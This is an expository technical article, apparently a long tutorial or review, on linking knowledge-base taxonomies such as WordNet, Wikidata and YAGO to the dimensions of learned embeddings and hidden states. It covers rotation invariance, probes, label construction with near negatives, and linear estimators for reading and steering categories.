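# Using knowledge-base taxonomies to name and align the dimensions of learned representations

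## Vector spaces, taxonomies and the reasons for joining them

A learned representation is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to an item such as a word, a person or a photograph. This list is a vector, and it locates the item in a space with one dimension for each number, often several hundred. Items that the model treats alike tend to lie close together, but the individual dimensions have no names. In a taxonomy, people have named categories such as "mammal" or "country" and ordered them from general to specific, but without distances between categories or degrees of membership. Some researchers search a finished vector space for a taxonomy's categories, while others train the space so that every category has a place in it from the start. Both hope to describe what part of a vector represents in words people already use.

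The word "representation" covers both embeddings and hidden states. An embedding is a vector that a model stores once per item. A hidden state is an intermediate vector that a network computes for a particular input.

### Why a single coordinate usually means nothing

Suppose a model has given four living things two numbers each.

| Entity | Vector | Vector after a rotation | Score along (0.6, 0.8) after the rotation |
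|---|---|---|---|
| otter | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| heron | (1, −2) | (2.2, −0.4) | 1 |
| oak | (−1, 2) | (−2.2, 0.4) | −1 |
| fern | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) | −1 |

In the original vectors, the first coordinate is 1 for both animals and −1 for both plants, so it could be labelled "animal". Rotating the plane by about 53 degrees replaces each point (x, y) with (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), and neither coordinate then separates animals from plants. The dot products, which are the sums of the products of matching entries, stay the same. For otter and heron, the dot product is 1·1 + 2·(−2) = −3 before the rotation and (−1)·2.2 + 2·(−0.4) = −3 after it, and those of the other pairs are also unchanged. This holds for any rotation matrix Q, because QᵀQ = I and therefore (Qu)·(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u·v.

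Many training objectives depend on the vectors only through dot products. One example is GloVe, a word-embedding method that *Entity Embeddings with Conceptual Subspaces as a Basis for Plausible Reasoning* (Jameel and Schockaert, 2016) adapts to entities. GloVe gives each word i a vector w_i and a second vector c_i for its role as context, and adjusts them until w_i·c_j + b_i + b_j is close to log x_ij. Here x_ij counts how often word j occurs near word i, and the b's are constants. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the loss, so the objective doesn't favor an orientation in which "animal" lies along an axis.

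The freedom extends beyond rotation. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that in GloVe, word2vec and latent semantic analysis the word matrix V and the context matrix U enter the objective only as the product UV. For any invertible matrix C, UC⁻¹ and CV have the same product and so fit equally well. C can stretch or shear the space, changing the angles between words. In 300 dimensions, rotations account for 44,850 of C's 90,000 degrees of freedom. The objective alone therefore does not fix the angle between two category directions, so a right angle between them may not be meaningful.

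Networks with several layers have the same freedom wherever one linear map follows another. If the first layer computes W₁x and the second multiplies by W₂, inserting a rotation O and its inverse between them gives W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which leaves the output unchanged. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that a single neuron in such a network could represent any feature. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) includes a proposition on this for models that feed embeddings into a prediction layer, and advises against interpreting specific coordinate values.

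The rotation moves the old first axis to (0.6, 0.8). The last column of the table gives each rotated vector's dot product with this direction, and these values separate the animals from the plants as cleanly as before. A category can therefore have a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions, even in a space where no single coordinate has a meaning we could name.

### Where the argument stops

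The argument holds only if no operation on the vector depends on how the space is rotated, and a nonlinearity applied to each coordinate separately does. A ReLU, for example, replaces negative entries with zero, so it leaves the otter's (1, 2) unchanged. If the vector is first rotated to (−1, 2), the ReLU changes it to (0, 2), and reversing the rotation gives (1.6, 1.2) instead of (1, 2). A sparsity penalty also depends on the rotation. The usual one adds up absolute values, and for the heron that sum is 3 before the rotation and 2.6 after it, so training with the penalty can favour some orientations over others.

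Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture singles out in this way. They add that a privileged axis need not be meaningful. They found that when features occur rarely enough, small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data represent more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are not quite perpendicular. They call this superposition. A unit (a single coordinate that the network computes) then responds to several unrelated features, so no single name fits it.

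The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, contains a borderline case. Its layers pass hidden states along the "residual stream", and each layer takes input from the stream and adds output to it through full matrices. In theory, this makes the stream's axes arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a 200-million-parameter model throughout and saw almost no change in its loss. Yet in a typical layer of their baseline model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which a random orientation would have spread thinly over all of them. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes and suspected the optimizer, Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains the mechanism. If a network's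 parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain gradient descent yields the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam yields a different one.

The newest measurement suggests that these favoured axes carry little meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each of a set of linguistic properties to the one coordinate that tracked it best in each of 12 language models. They then repeated the matching after random rotations and after the best rotation they could find. One property was category membership, tested on 551 pairs such as "caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems". For this property, the models' own axes beat random ones by an average of 0.046 in correlation, and were better in 10 of the 12 models. The best rotation beat the models'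 own axes in all 12 models for every property tested, and by a much larger margin.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the hidden states of Pythia-70m, a small language model, differ between nine training runs by what looks like a rotation drawn uniformly at random. I doubt this contradicts de Varda and colleagues' finding that separately trained models agree a little on their axes, although the two results sound incompatible.

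McCann's evidence is the rotation's distance from the identity and the spread of its eigenvalues, but simply reordering the axes would give almost exactly the same distance. Neither test would detect a slight tendency for single axes to recur. The two papers agree on the practical point that a category is unlikely to correspond neatly to one coordinate of the residual stream.

### Taxonomies, ontologies and axioms

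A taxonomy uses two relations, and Wikidata, the public knowledge base that anyone can edit, has a property for each. Douglas Adams is an "instance of" human, and human is a "subclass of" person. An instance of a class also belongs to every class above it, so Adams is also a person. Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024) note in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* that Wikidata does not infer these memberships, so a query for all persons has to follow the subclass links.

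"Instance of" does not chain the way "subclass of" does. *YAGO 4.5* (Suchanek, Alam and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "scientist", which in Wikidata is both a subclass of person and an instance of profession. Albert Einstein was a scientist and therefore a person, but a program that follows both kinds of link indiscriminately will also wrongly conclude that he was a profession.

Four resources supply most of the categories in this field:

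- WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms ("synsets"), one per meaning, and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of".
- Wikidata held more than 123 million entries in October 2026; in 2024 Patel-Schneider and Doğan counted anywhere from 115,000 to 17 million categories in it, depending on what qualifies as one.
- YAGO 4.5 places a small, hand-checked set of top categories over a cleaned part of Wikidata's taxonomy, for 49 million entities and 133,000 categories.
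- The Gene Ontology describes what genes do, with 39,906 terms for molecular functions, biological processes and cellular components in the release that Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, describe.

The Gene Ontology also has a "part of" relation, which must not be confused with "is a", because a component of an organelle is not a kind of organelle.

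An ontology adds logical statements, called axioms, to a taxonomy. A common axiom states that two categories are disjoint, for instance that no plant is an animal. Suchanek and colleagues declare nearly all of YAGO's top categories disjoint, and they left out about 9,000 Wikidata subclass links that would have put a category under two disjoint ones. Wikidata also has disjointness statements but does not enforce them, so a model trained on its data is trained on contradictions too. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) counts about 10 million violations, of which 2.2 million are items classified as both abstract and concrete.

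### Conceptual spaces

Much of the work on joining taxonomies to vectors takes its goal from Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. In that theory an entity is a point, a natural property is a convex region, and the dimensions are the salient features of the domain. A space of wines might have dimensions for sweetness, acidity and tannin. A region is convex if everything between two of its members also belongs to it, so any wine between two dry wines is also dry. Regions can also represent borderline cases, and Jameel and Schockaert place an ice cream shop inside the region for shops but near its edge. They stress two differences from word embeddings, which put all words into one space with essentially meaningless dimensions and do not distinguish entities from properties. Schockaert (2018) explains in *Knowledge Representation with Conceptual Spaces* that the extra structure would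 let one ask for films that are scarier than *Jurassic Park* but otherwise similar. But such spaces are harder to learn from data alone.

A taxonomy can supply part of the missing structure. Jameel and Schockaert use it during training, with a penalty that pushes all entities of the same type into a common low-dimensional subspace. Idahl, Khosla and Anand (2019), in *Finding Interpretable Concept Spaces in Node Embeddings using Knowledge Bases*, leave the trained embedding unchanged and learn a linear projection for each YAGO category that brings the category's members close together.

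### Probes, sparse autoencoders and scores

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a category from a representation. The most common kind computes w·x + b for a vector x and predicts "mammal" when the result is above zero. Its weights w define a direction, and rotating the space only rotates w. The probe has to be tested on entities that were not used to train it, because in a space of several hundred dimensions it can separate a few dozen training items by chance.

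A sparse autoencoder is an added network, trained without labels, that turns a hidden state h into a longer list of unit activations, z = ReLU(Ah + a), and then reconstructs h as Dz + d. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z, so that only a few units are active at once. The nonlinearity and sparsity penalty give the unit activations privileged axes, which is why people look for categories there. The units are still specific to one model. McCann applied an autoencoder from one Pythia run to the hidden states of another, and it reconstructed them worse than a constant guess. Rotating the second run's hidden states into the first run's frame brought the share of variance explained to within 0.025 of its usual level.

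Researchers often score a match by its precision, recall and F1. Suppose 20 of 100 entities are mammals, and a unit is active for 25 entities, 15 of which are mammals. Its precision is the share of its activations that are for mammals, 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall is the share of mammals it is active for, 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67, and is high only when both are high. Accuracy is a poor substitute for rare categories, because a unit that is never active would be 80% accurate in this example without detecting any mammals.

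### Three claims and the routes to them

The claim "the model represents mammals" can mean that the category is readable from the vector. A probe that scores well on unseen entities is enough to establish this, but its scores don't show which property it relies on.

The claim that a particular direction is specific to the category is stronger. The direction (0.6, 0.8) separates otter and heron from oak and fern perfectly, but it would do so just as well if it tracked the ability to move rather than being an animal. Testing it on sea anemones and motor cars would distinguish these two possibilities. Evidence for specificity therefore has to include near misses, and high precision against randomly chosen entities is weak evidence.

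The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction to produce its behaviour. Even a perfectly specific direction may hold information that no later layer uses, and a probe cannot show this because it is not part of the model. To settle the question, researchers have to change the vector along that direction while the model runs and observe what happens to the output.

The table matches each situation to a route. "Labels" are lists of items known to belong to a category, usually taken from the taxonomy. Where the aim is logical faithfulness, the route is retraining with the ontology's axioms as constraints. A representation is logically faithful if a statement holds in its geometry exactly when it follows from the ontology.

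| Retraining allowed? | Labels available? | Claim needed | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | One can read the category from the vector | Fit a probe or a projection to the finished vectors |
| No | Yes | A direction or unit is specific to the category | Score directions, existing units or sparse-autoencoder units against the category and its near misses |
| No | Yes | The model uses the direction | Find a specific direction, then intervene on it |
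| No | No | Any of the three | Train a sparse autoencoder for candidate units, then gather labels to test them |
| Yes | Yes | Reading or specificity | Train with a coordinate or subspace reserved for each category, then test on unseen items |
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the direction | Tie categories to units during training, then intervene on those units |
| Yes | No | Any of the three | Train with a sparsity penalty to privilege the axes, then gather labels before naming them |

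## Turning a taxonomy into labelled examples

Most of these routes need labels: for each category, some items that belong to it (positives) and some that don't (negatives). A taxonomy contains only part of the positives and almost none of the negatives, so researchers have to build both. The usual order is:

1. Choose a knowledge base.
2. Link its entries to the items the model has vectors for.
3. Pass membership up to every higher category.
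4. Drop categories with too few members.
5. Choose negatives.
6. Split the items into a training set and a test set.

The vectors stay the same throughout, but a category's score can change a great deal with the choices in steps 3, 5 and 6.

### Choosing a knowledge base

If the model's items are words, WordNet is the natural source, because its categories are sets of words. It covers people, places and organisations much less well. Jameel and Schockaert cite a count of about 7,000 individuals among the 51,000 entries at the bottom of WordNet 1.7's hierarchy. They used Wikidata, where Barack Obama has the type "human". Freebase, a knowledge base that closed in 2015, also lists him as a film subject, a musical artist and a building occupant. Items that share one of those types may have little else in common, even if the types aren't exactly false.

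Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2025) explain in *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design* that people in Wikidata should be instances of "human" and of none of its subclasses. A separate property records their occupations. Wikidata does have a class "plumber" below "human", but nothing makes a human with that occupation an instance of it. A script that follows only "instance of" and "subclass of" will therefore find hardly any plumbers or physicists. It can find them by also collecting members through "occupation", as Peng, Bonald and Alam (2024) do in *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models*.

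In YAGO 4.5, professions are subclasses of "person", partly because Suchanek and colleagues wanted to keep links such as the one from physicist to scientist. The older version that Idahl and colleagues used has Wikipedia categories such as "Nuclear physicist" at the bottom and WordNet classes above them. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) describes how YAGO 4 later took its upper classes from Schema.org, a vocabulary for marking up web pages, and its entities from Wikidata. A "YAGO category" in an older paper may therefore not exist in the current release.

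Some researchers use language models to generate examples. In WordNet, the subcategories of "animal" include "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", which makes it awkward to gather words for "fish" or "insect". For their illustrations, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT-4 generate the words and checked them by hand. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, had GPT-5 propose people and organisations, then kept those that exist in Wikidata. That check doesn't show whether a real person has been put in the right category.

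### Linking entries to vectors

For their main experiments, Park and colleagues took each WordNet synset and collected the words in all the synsets below it. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, then kept the words that match a single token of the language model Gemma. (A token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit.)

This recipe puts a word into every category that fits any of its senses. "Crane" is labelled as both a bird and a machine, although the model stores only one vector for it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, dropped candidate words with more than one sense. This makes their labels cleaner but biases the sample towards words with narrow meanings. A study of hidden states can instead put the word in a sentence that makes its sense clear.

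Keeping only single tokens rules out most names. For a name such as "Babe Ruth", Sakata and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token, where the model has already processed the rest of the name. However, some names contain their own label. Their data place "The New York Times Company" under "company", so the hidden state at the end of that name may reflect the word "Company" as much as anything the model has learned about the newspaper.

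Entity embeddings need a different link between the taxonomy and the learned vectors. Jameel and Schockaert linked each Wikidata entry to its Wikipedia article and learned the entity's vector from the article's words and the text around mentions of the entity elsewhere. They kept only entities mentioned in at least ten articles, which left 1,292,702 entities and favoured well-known ones.

### Passing membership upward

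Let D(c) be the items that the knowledge base lists directly under category c. The full membership M(c) contains the items in D(c) and in M(d) for every subcategory d of c. Knowledge bases tend to list an item only under its most specific categories, so using D(c) alone could make Einstein a negative example of a scientist.

The same step spreads mistakes. In the Wikidata release of March 2024, Peng and colleagues found a chain from "city" to "spatial entity" to "geometric object" to "mathematical object", which makes Paris a mathematical object. If one link in a hundred is wrong and errors are independent, a ten-link chain has only about a 90% chance of being correct (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). Because M(c) pools the members from every chain, one bad chain is enough to add a false member. In *WiCleanData*, Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026) counted an average of 75 chains to the top category in the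 Wikidata release of 9 May 2026.

Many of these paths exist by design, since a category may have several parents. Doğan and Patel-Schneider defend this practice with the example of vehicles, which can be divided into manned and unmanned or into land, water, air and space vehicles. Some methods, though, need a tree, in which each category has only one parent. Nava and Wyart made one from WordNet by choosing the parents that put each category as deep as possible. Such a tree is fine for measuring distances, but it can produce wrong labels. In 2024, Wikidata had "tweezers" under both "forceps" and "hand tool", and a tree that kept only the link to "forceps" would have made tweezers a negative example of a hand tool.

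Small categories should be removed only after each category's members have also been added to its parent categories. Otherwise, a category whose members are all listed under its subcategories will look empty. In the May 2026 release, 93% of Wikidata's 4.2 million classes had no instances. Jameel and Schockaert's types ranged from "human", with 191,211 entities, to "candy", with 10, which is far too few to test a probe on. Park and colleagues kept only categories with at least 50 words, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

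### Near and far negatives

Knowledge bases seldom record what an item is not. The common remedy is to assume that anything absent from the taxonomy is false, which is called the closed-world assumption. *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (2024) applies it to pairs of categories, treating a pair as a negative example if the hierarchy neither records nor implies that one is a kind of the other.

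Disjointness axioms give safer negative examples, but most are far in meaning from the class being labelled. YAGO 4.5 declares people and places disjoint, so every city is a certain negative for "physicist", but not a very informative one. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* reports that most of Wikidata's disjointness statements concern very specific classes, such as "first Monday of the month". Some statements are also wrong, including one that declares watercraft and aircraft disjoint even though a seaplane is both.

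Informative negatives are categories close to the positive in the taxonomy. *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (2023) draws half its candidate negative pairs from random categories and half from siblings (categories with the same parent). It keeps a pair only if it passes a check that the two categories can plausibly be disjoint, because siblings may overlap. A person can be both a physicist and a chemist, for example. For images of plants and animals, *Global and Local Entailment Learning for Natural World Imagery* (2025) uses a cousin of the positive (a child of its parent's sibling), so the negative for a species is always another species rather than a family or an order.

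The choice of negatives can decide the result. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) uses a language model to write sentences from an ontology, reword each one to make a positive, and make a negative by a small change such as swapping in a sibling category. MPNet, a widely used sentence-embedding model, could not separate the positives from the negatives, a failure that random negatives would not have exposed. The test is deliberately hard, because the negatives share more wording with the original sentence than the positives do.

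Most authors call near negatives "hard", but Idahl and colleagues call them "soft" and reserve "hard" for far negatives.

### What to hold out

The simplest split is random. Park and colleagues fit each category on 70% of its words and test on the other 30%. If the word list includes plurals and capitalised forms, "dog" may land in the training set and "dogs" in the test set, and recognising "dogs" then takes very little generalisation.

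Sakata and colleagues hold out whole branches. In their location data, where the relation is "is part of" instead of a taxonomy's "is a kind of", they train on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test on Asia and Africa. This tests whether what the method learned about European cities and countries carries over to countries it has never seen. A random split would measure whether a direction for "Japan" learned from some Japanese cities also fits the others.

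That test doesn't work for ordinary probes, because a classifier can't predict a label, such as "Japan", that wasn't in its training data. So Sakata and colleagues had to add some of the test data to their baseline classifier's training set. Their own method doesn't need this because it computes a direction for a new country from the model's representation of the country's name.

One compromise for a probe is to hold out a single branch, either inside the category or among its negatives. For example, one could train a "scientist" probe on physicists and chemists and test it on biologists.

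### A worked example: theoretical physicists

Suppose a small YAGO-style tree has "theoretical physicist" under "physicist", "physicist" under "scientist" and "scientist" under "person". Idahl and colleagues grade each negative example by the number of steps from the target category up to the first category that also contains the example. If the target is "theoretical physicist", other physicists are at distance 1, other scientists at distance 2 and other people at distance 3.

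| Distance | Entities for training | Held out at random (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Albert Einstein, Paul Dirac, Wolfgang Pauli, Richard Feynman | Maria Goeppert Mayer |
| 1 | Marie Curie, Ernest Rutherford, Michael Faraday, Enrico Fermi | Chien-Shiung Wu |
| 2 | Donald Knuth, Grace Hopper, Barbara Liskov, Dorothy Hodgkin | Linus Pauling |
| 3 | Jane Austen, Pablo Picasso, Ella Fitzgerald, Pelé | Frida Kahlo |

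Curie appears in the tree as both a physicist and a chemist, so her distance could be 1 or 2. Each entity gets its lowest distance, so hers is 1. When each class's members are also counted in the classes above it, "physicist" has 10 members, "scientist" has 15 and "person" has 20.

A direction that tracks physicists in general, scored on all twenty people as a detector of theoretical physicists, accepts the top two rows. If the data contained only the distance-3 negatives, its precision would be 5/5 = 1.00 and it would look perfect. Including the distance-1 negatives lowers its precision to 5/10 = 0.50.

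In a real taxonomy the far groups are much larger, so near negatives are rare unless someone samples them on purpose. With 1,000 other physicists, 20,000 other scientists and a million other people, a random negative would be a physicist about once in a thousand draws. Idahl and colleagues pick the distance first, with equal chances, and then an entity at that distance. Here that would make every third negative a physicist. (They also use the distance in their training loss, which the next section explains.)

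To hold out a branch, one could remove all chemists from training and test whether the probe still rejects them. Curie would have to be removed along with Pauling and Hodgkin, because keeping her as a physicist would leave a chemist in the training data.

### Keeping only what the model knows

A language model can't represent a fact it never learned, so some studies first remove the facts the model gets wrong. Sakata and colleagues asked each model a five-option multiple-choice question about every item and kept the items that model answered correctly. Across four models, this left between 20,820 and 25,037 of 27,971 places, but only 1,302 to 1,959 of 4,464 research topics.

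A high score on the remaining items shows that the method can read out facts the model already gets right, but not how much of the taxonomy the model represents. For research topics, the filter removes more than half of the taxonomy. It also removes the cases where the model consistently follows a different scheme from the taxonomy's, which may be the most interesting ones.

Some of the remaining topics are lucky guesses. If a model either knows the answer or picks one of the five options at random, then of the 1,302 topics kept for Llama 3.2 3B, it would know roughly 512 and have guessed the other 790. Real guessing isn't that uniform, but with so few items left, I would want several differently worded questions per item before calling them known.

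Each model also ends up with its own test set. To compare models, Sakata and colleagues use only the items that all four answered correctly, which is fair to the models but biases the comparison towards easy facts.

### Missing, wrong and contradictory labels

Under the closed-world assumption, every missing membership becomes a false negative label. For example, one of Idahl and colleagues' rankings put "Leaders of organizations" first among Donald Trump's categories, but YAGO did not list him there. The embedding was correct, but an automatic score would have counted this as an error.

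Missing labels affect near negatives most. In the worked example, Fermi is a negative because the tree lists him only as an experimental physicist, though he also did important theoretical work. A perfect probe would accept him, so its measured precision would be 5/6 ≈ 0.83. His missing label makes a fifth of the negatives at distance 1 wrong, but only a fifteenth of all negatives. It is worth checking the near negatives that a probe accepts before attributing the errors to the probe.

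Recent studies report alarming error rates in Wikidata. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) examined five samples of 100 entities from each of six fields. It found structural faults in at least 40% of the entities in most fields, and in 80% to nearly 100% in areas such as genetics and geography. These percentages are not rates of false labels, because the study counts any item that is both an instance and a subclass as faulty, even if both statements are reasonable. Some labels are plainly false, however, such as the one that classifies Nishi-Wakamatsu Station, a railway station, as a human settlement.

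Similarly, Peng and colleagues report about 6 million violations of Wikidata's type constraints in 2026, which are rules about what kinds of item a property applies to. They add that many of the facts that break these rules are true. Neither study gives the share of inherited memberships that are wrong, which is the number someone making labels would most want.

Peng and colleagues' 2026 study also proposes a way to repair the taxonomy. Three language models vote on whether each subclass link holds, and whether it holds in reverse. The pipeline then cuts links or merges classes accordingly and removes empty and obscure classes, which takes Wikidata from 4.2 million classes to 35,000 and from 75 paths to 5. Checking links one at a time misses errors that build up along a chain, so "book" still ends up below "state". Using language models to decide which links are true also introduces circularity,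 because it makes a later match between a language model's representations and the taxonomy less surprising.

Contradictions need a different treatment. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* traces them back to the most general classes that fall under two disjoint ones. Of these 14,480 cases, 10,656 came from "gene", which Wikidata used for both an abstract sequence of bases and a physical molecule. Correcting the entry for "gene" would fix those 10,656.

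No such correction exists for "ice cream shop". CYC, a hand-built ontology of everyday knowledge, treats it as disjoint from "restaurant", while Wikipedia lists it as a kind of restaurant. Jameel and Schockaert attribute this conflict to the vagueness of the categories rather than to a mistake in either source. Merging the two sources makes "ice cream shop" both a positive and a certain negative example of "restaurant". It is sensible to leave it out of both training and scoring, then check whether the representation places it near the boundary.

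## Finding the place of a category in a trained space

Once a category has positive and negative examples, researchers can look for its place among the trained vectors. The simplest method averages the positives, and the most complex one covered here learns a separate linear map for each category. More complex methods can pick out categories that simpler ones miss, but they need more examples and are more likely to overfit.

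In the table, μ₁ is the mean of the positives, μ₀ is the mean of the negatives, and Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. The matrix Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how widely items spread around their class mean in each direction.

| Estimator | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Category mean | distance ‖x − μ₁‖ | Members form a round cluster |
| Difference of means | score Δμ·x | Both classes spread equally in all directions |
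| Linear classifier | score w·x + b, with w and b fitted to the labels | A flat boundary separates the classes |
| Ranking direction | w·xᵢ > w·xⱼ whenever i has more of the property | The property increases steadily along a line |
| Linear discriminant | score (Σ⁻¹Δμ)·x | Both classes have the same covariance |
| Learned projection | distance ‖P(x − μ₁)‖, with the matrix P fitted to the labels | Members form a cluster after some linear map |

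### From an average to a learned map

Computing a category mean requires no negatives, which helps when negatives are unreliable. But an entity's distance to that mean is hard to interpret on its own, because an unusual entity may be far from every mean. Comparing its distances to the category mean μ₁ and the mean of the negatives μ₀ is more informative. This is equivalent to scoring the entity x along Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, because ‖x − μ₀‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖² equals 2Δμ·x plus a constant. Using near negatives therefore changes the direction of Δμ. If the category is theoretical physicists and the negatives are other physicists, Δμ points towards whatever distinguishes the two groups.

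A linear classifier, such as logistic regression or a support vector machine, sets w to reduce classification errors, usually with a penalty on the size of w. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) note that the direction of w can change with the strength of the penalty and the random seed, especially when there are few examples.

Ranking directions suit properties that come in degrees. Jameel and Schockaert tested them on 73 problems, such as ordering people by date of birth or countries by population, and scored them on entities held out of training. In vectors from skip-gram, a version of word2vec, the average rank correlation was 0.155, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. It was 0.319 in embeddings they trained with Wikidata's types and relations.

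Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means, Δμ, for the covariance within each class, Σ. The resulting direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ, has the highest ratio of variance between the classes to variance within them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score separates them better than the projection onto this direction. Σ is hard to estimate because it has 45,150 distinct entries in a 300-dimensional space, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimate has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to its diagonal, which gives (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. Increasing λ weakens the covariance correction and brings the direction closer to the plain difference of means.

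The correction also removes an arbitrary choice. As Carrington and colleagues pointed out, GloVe's objective leaves open how the space is stretched. Suppose an invertible matrix C replaces every vector x with Cx. The discriminant score stays the same, because (CΣCᵀ)⁻¹CΔμ·Cx = Σ⁻¹Δμ·x, while the score along the mean difference becomes Δμ·CᵀCx. (Applying the correction to the whole space instead of one category is called whitening.)

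A learned projection has the most freedom. The squared distance after projection is (x − μ₁)ᵀPᵀP(x − μ₁), so P determines how much a difference in each direction counts. If PᵀP equals Σ⁻¹, this is the same as the discriminant's correction, but training can produce any other P that lowers the loss. A square P in 300 dimensions has 90,000 entries to fit.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the means of a category's members and non-members differ by Δμ = (1, 1), and both classes have covariance Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so their standard deviations are 2 on the first coordinate and 0.5 on the second. Along a direction w, the class means are w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw) standard deviations apart.

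This gives 2/√4.25 ≈ 0.97 for the mean difference. The discriminant direction is Σ⁻¹Δμ = (0.25, 4), and its separation is 4.25/√4.25 ≈ 2.06. The middle row of the table sets λ to 2.125, the average of the two variances. The last column assumes Gaussian classes.

| Direction | Separation | Chance that a random member outscores a random non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 1) | 0.97 | 75% |
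| Partly corrected, (0.16, 0.42) | 1.50 | 86% |
| Discriminant, (0.25, 4) | 2.06 | 93% |

The second coordinate alone would give a separation of 2.00. The mean difference does much worse because it gives equal weight to the first coordinate, which is mostly noise, while the discriminant gives that coordinate almost no weight.

### Why the best direction for reading may be a poor one for changing

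Adding the mean difference moves an average non-member from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the position of an average member. Adding a vector of the same length along the discriminant direction moves it to about (0.09, 1.41) instead, so the second coordinate overshoots and the first barely changes. If a later layer of the network uses the first coordinate to recognise the category, this change will have almost no effect on that layer.

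*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) draws the same distinction using two terms from neuroimaging. A "filter" is the direction along which a category can best be read, and a "pattern" is the direction in which the vectors move when the category changes. Multiplying the discriminant filter by the covariance recovers the pattern. In the example, Σ(0.25, 4) = (1, 1).

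Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on image classifiers. They made pairs of images with and without a feature, such as a timestamp added to a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the resulting change in the hidden state as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three data sets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than a support vector machine's weights were, although the weights separated the images better.

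Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap in language models. They varied λ in three models, with truthfulness and sentiment as the categories, and adjusted the strength of each push so that every direction disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. Reading the category worked best with λ near the average variance per dimension. At that setting, a random positive example outscored a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% along the mean difference. Changing the model worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference.

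For truthfulness, steering with the best reading direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the sentiment result largely to having used different texts for reading and steering. Neither concept comes from a taxonomy, so the gap for a category like "mammal" could be larger or smaller.

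The mean difference doesn't always work either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports categories that are present in a hidden state but not aligned with the model's output, and adding the mean difference for these categories has no effect. This is one reason some intervention methods compute a direction from the model's derivatives instead of from labelled examples. Even a direction that predicts its label significantly better than chance may not affect the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes such a direction in a small Qwen model, where removing it left the behaviour unchanged.

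### YAGO categories in Wikipedia's link graph

Idahl and colleagues compared the simplest estimator in the table with the most complex one. Their entities were Wikipedia pages, connected by the links between them. They embedded this graph with two methods that don't use YAGO. DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph and treats each walk as a sentence, so pages that often occur near each other on a walk get similar vectors. LINE gives similar vectors to pages that link to each other or have similar neighbours, which is roughly equivalent to taking walks of one step.

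The mean-based method averages the vectors of a category's members, leaving out the entity being described. It then measures that entity's distance to the average and repeats this for other categories to rank them.

Their second method first learns a linear projection for each category. It trains on triplets, each made up of two members of the category (the "anchor" and the "positive") and one entity from outside it (the "negative"). The loss for a triplet is

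max(d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m, 0),

where d is the distance after projection and m is the negative's distance from the category in the taxonomy. Suppose the category is "theoretical physicist", and the projection places Einstein and Dirac 0.5 apart. Marie Curie, another physicist, has m = 1. If she is 1.2 away from Einstein, the loss is 0.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.3. Jane Austen has m = 3, so at a distance of 2.9 she still contributes 0.5 − 2.9 + 3 = 0.6. The loss reaches zero once Curie is at least 1.5 away and Austen at least 3.5. The projected space therefore takes on some of the taxonomy's layout by design.

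Idahl and colleagues sampled 10,000 triplets for each category and trained for up to 100 passes over them, stopping early if the loss on a held-out 20% of the entities had not improved for five passes. They then scored each entity as before, by its distance to the average of the members, but in the category's projected space.

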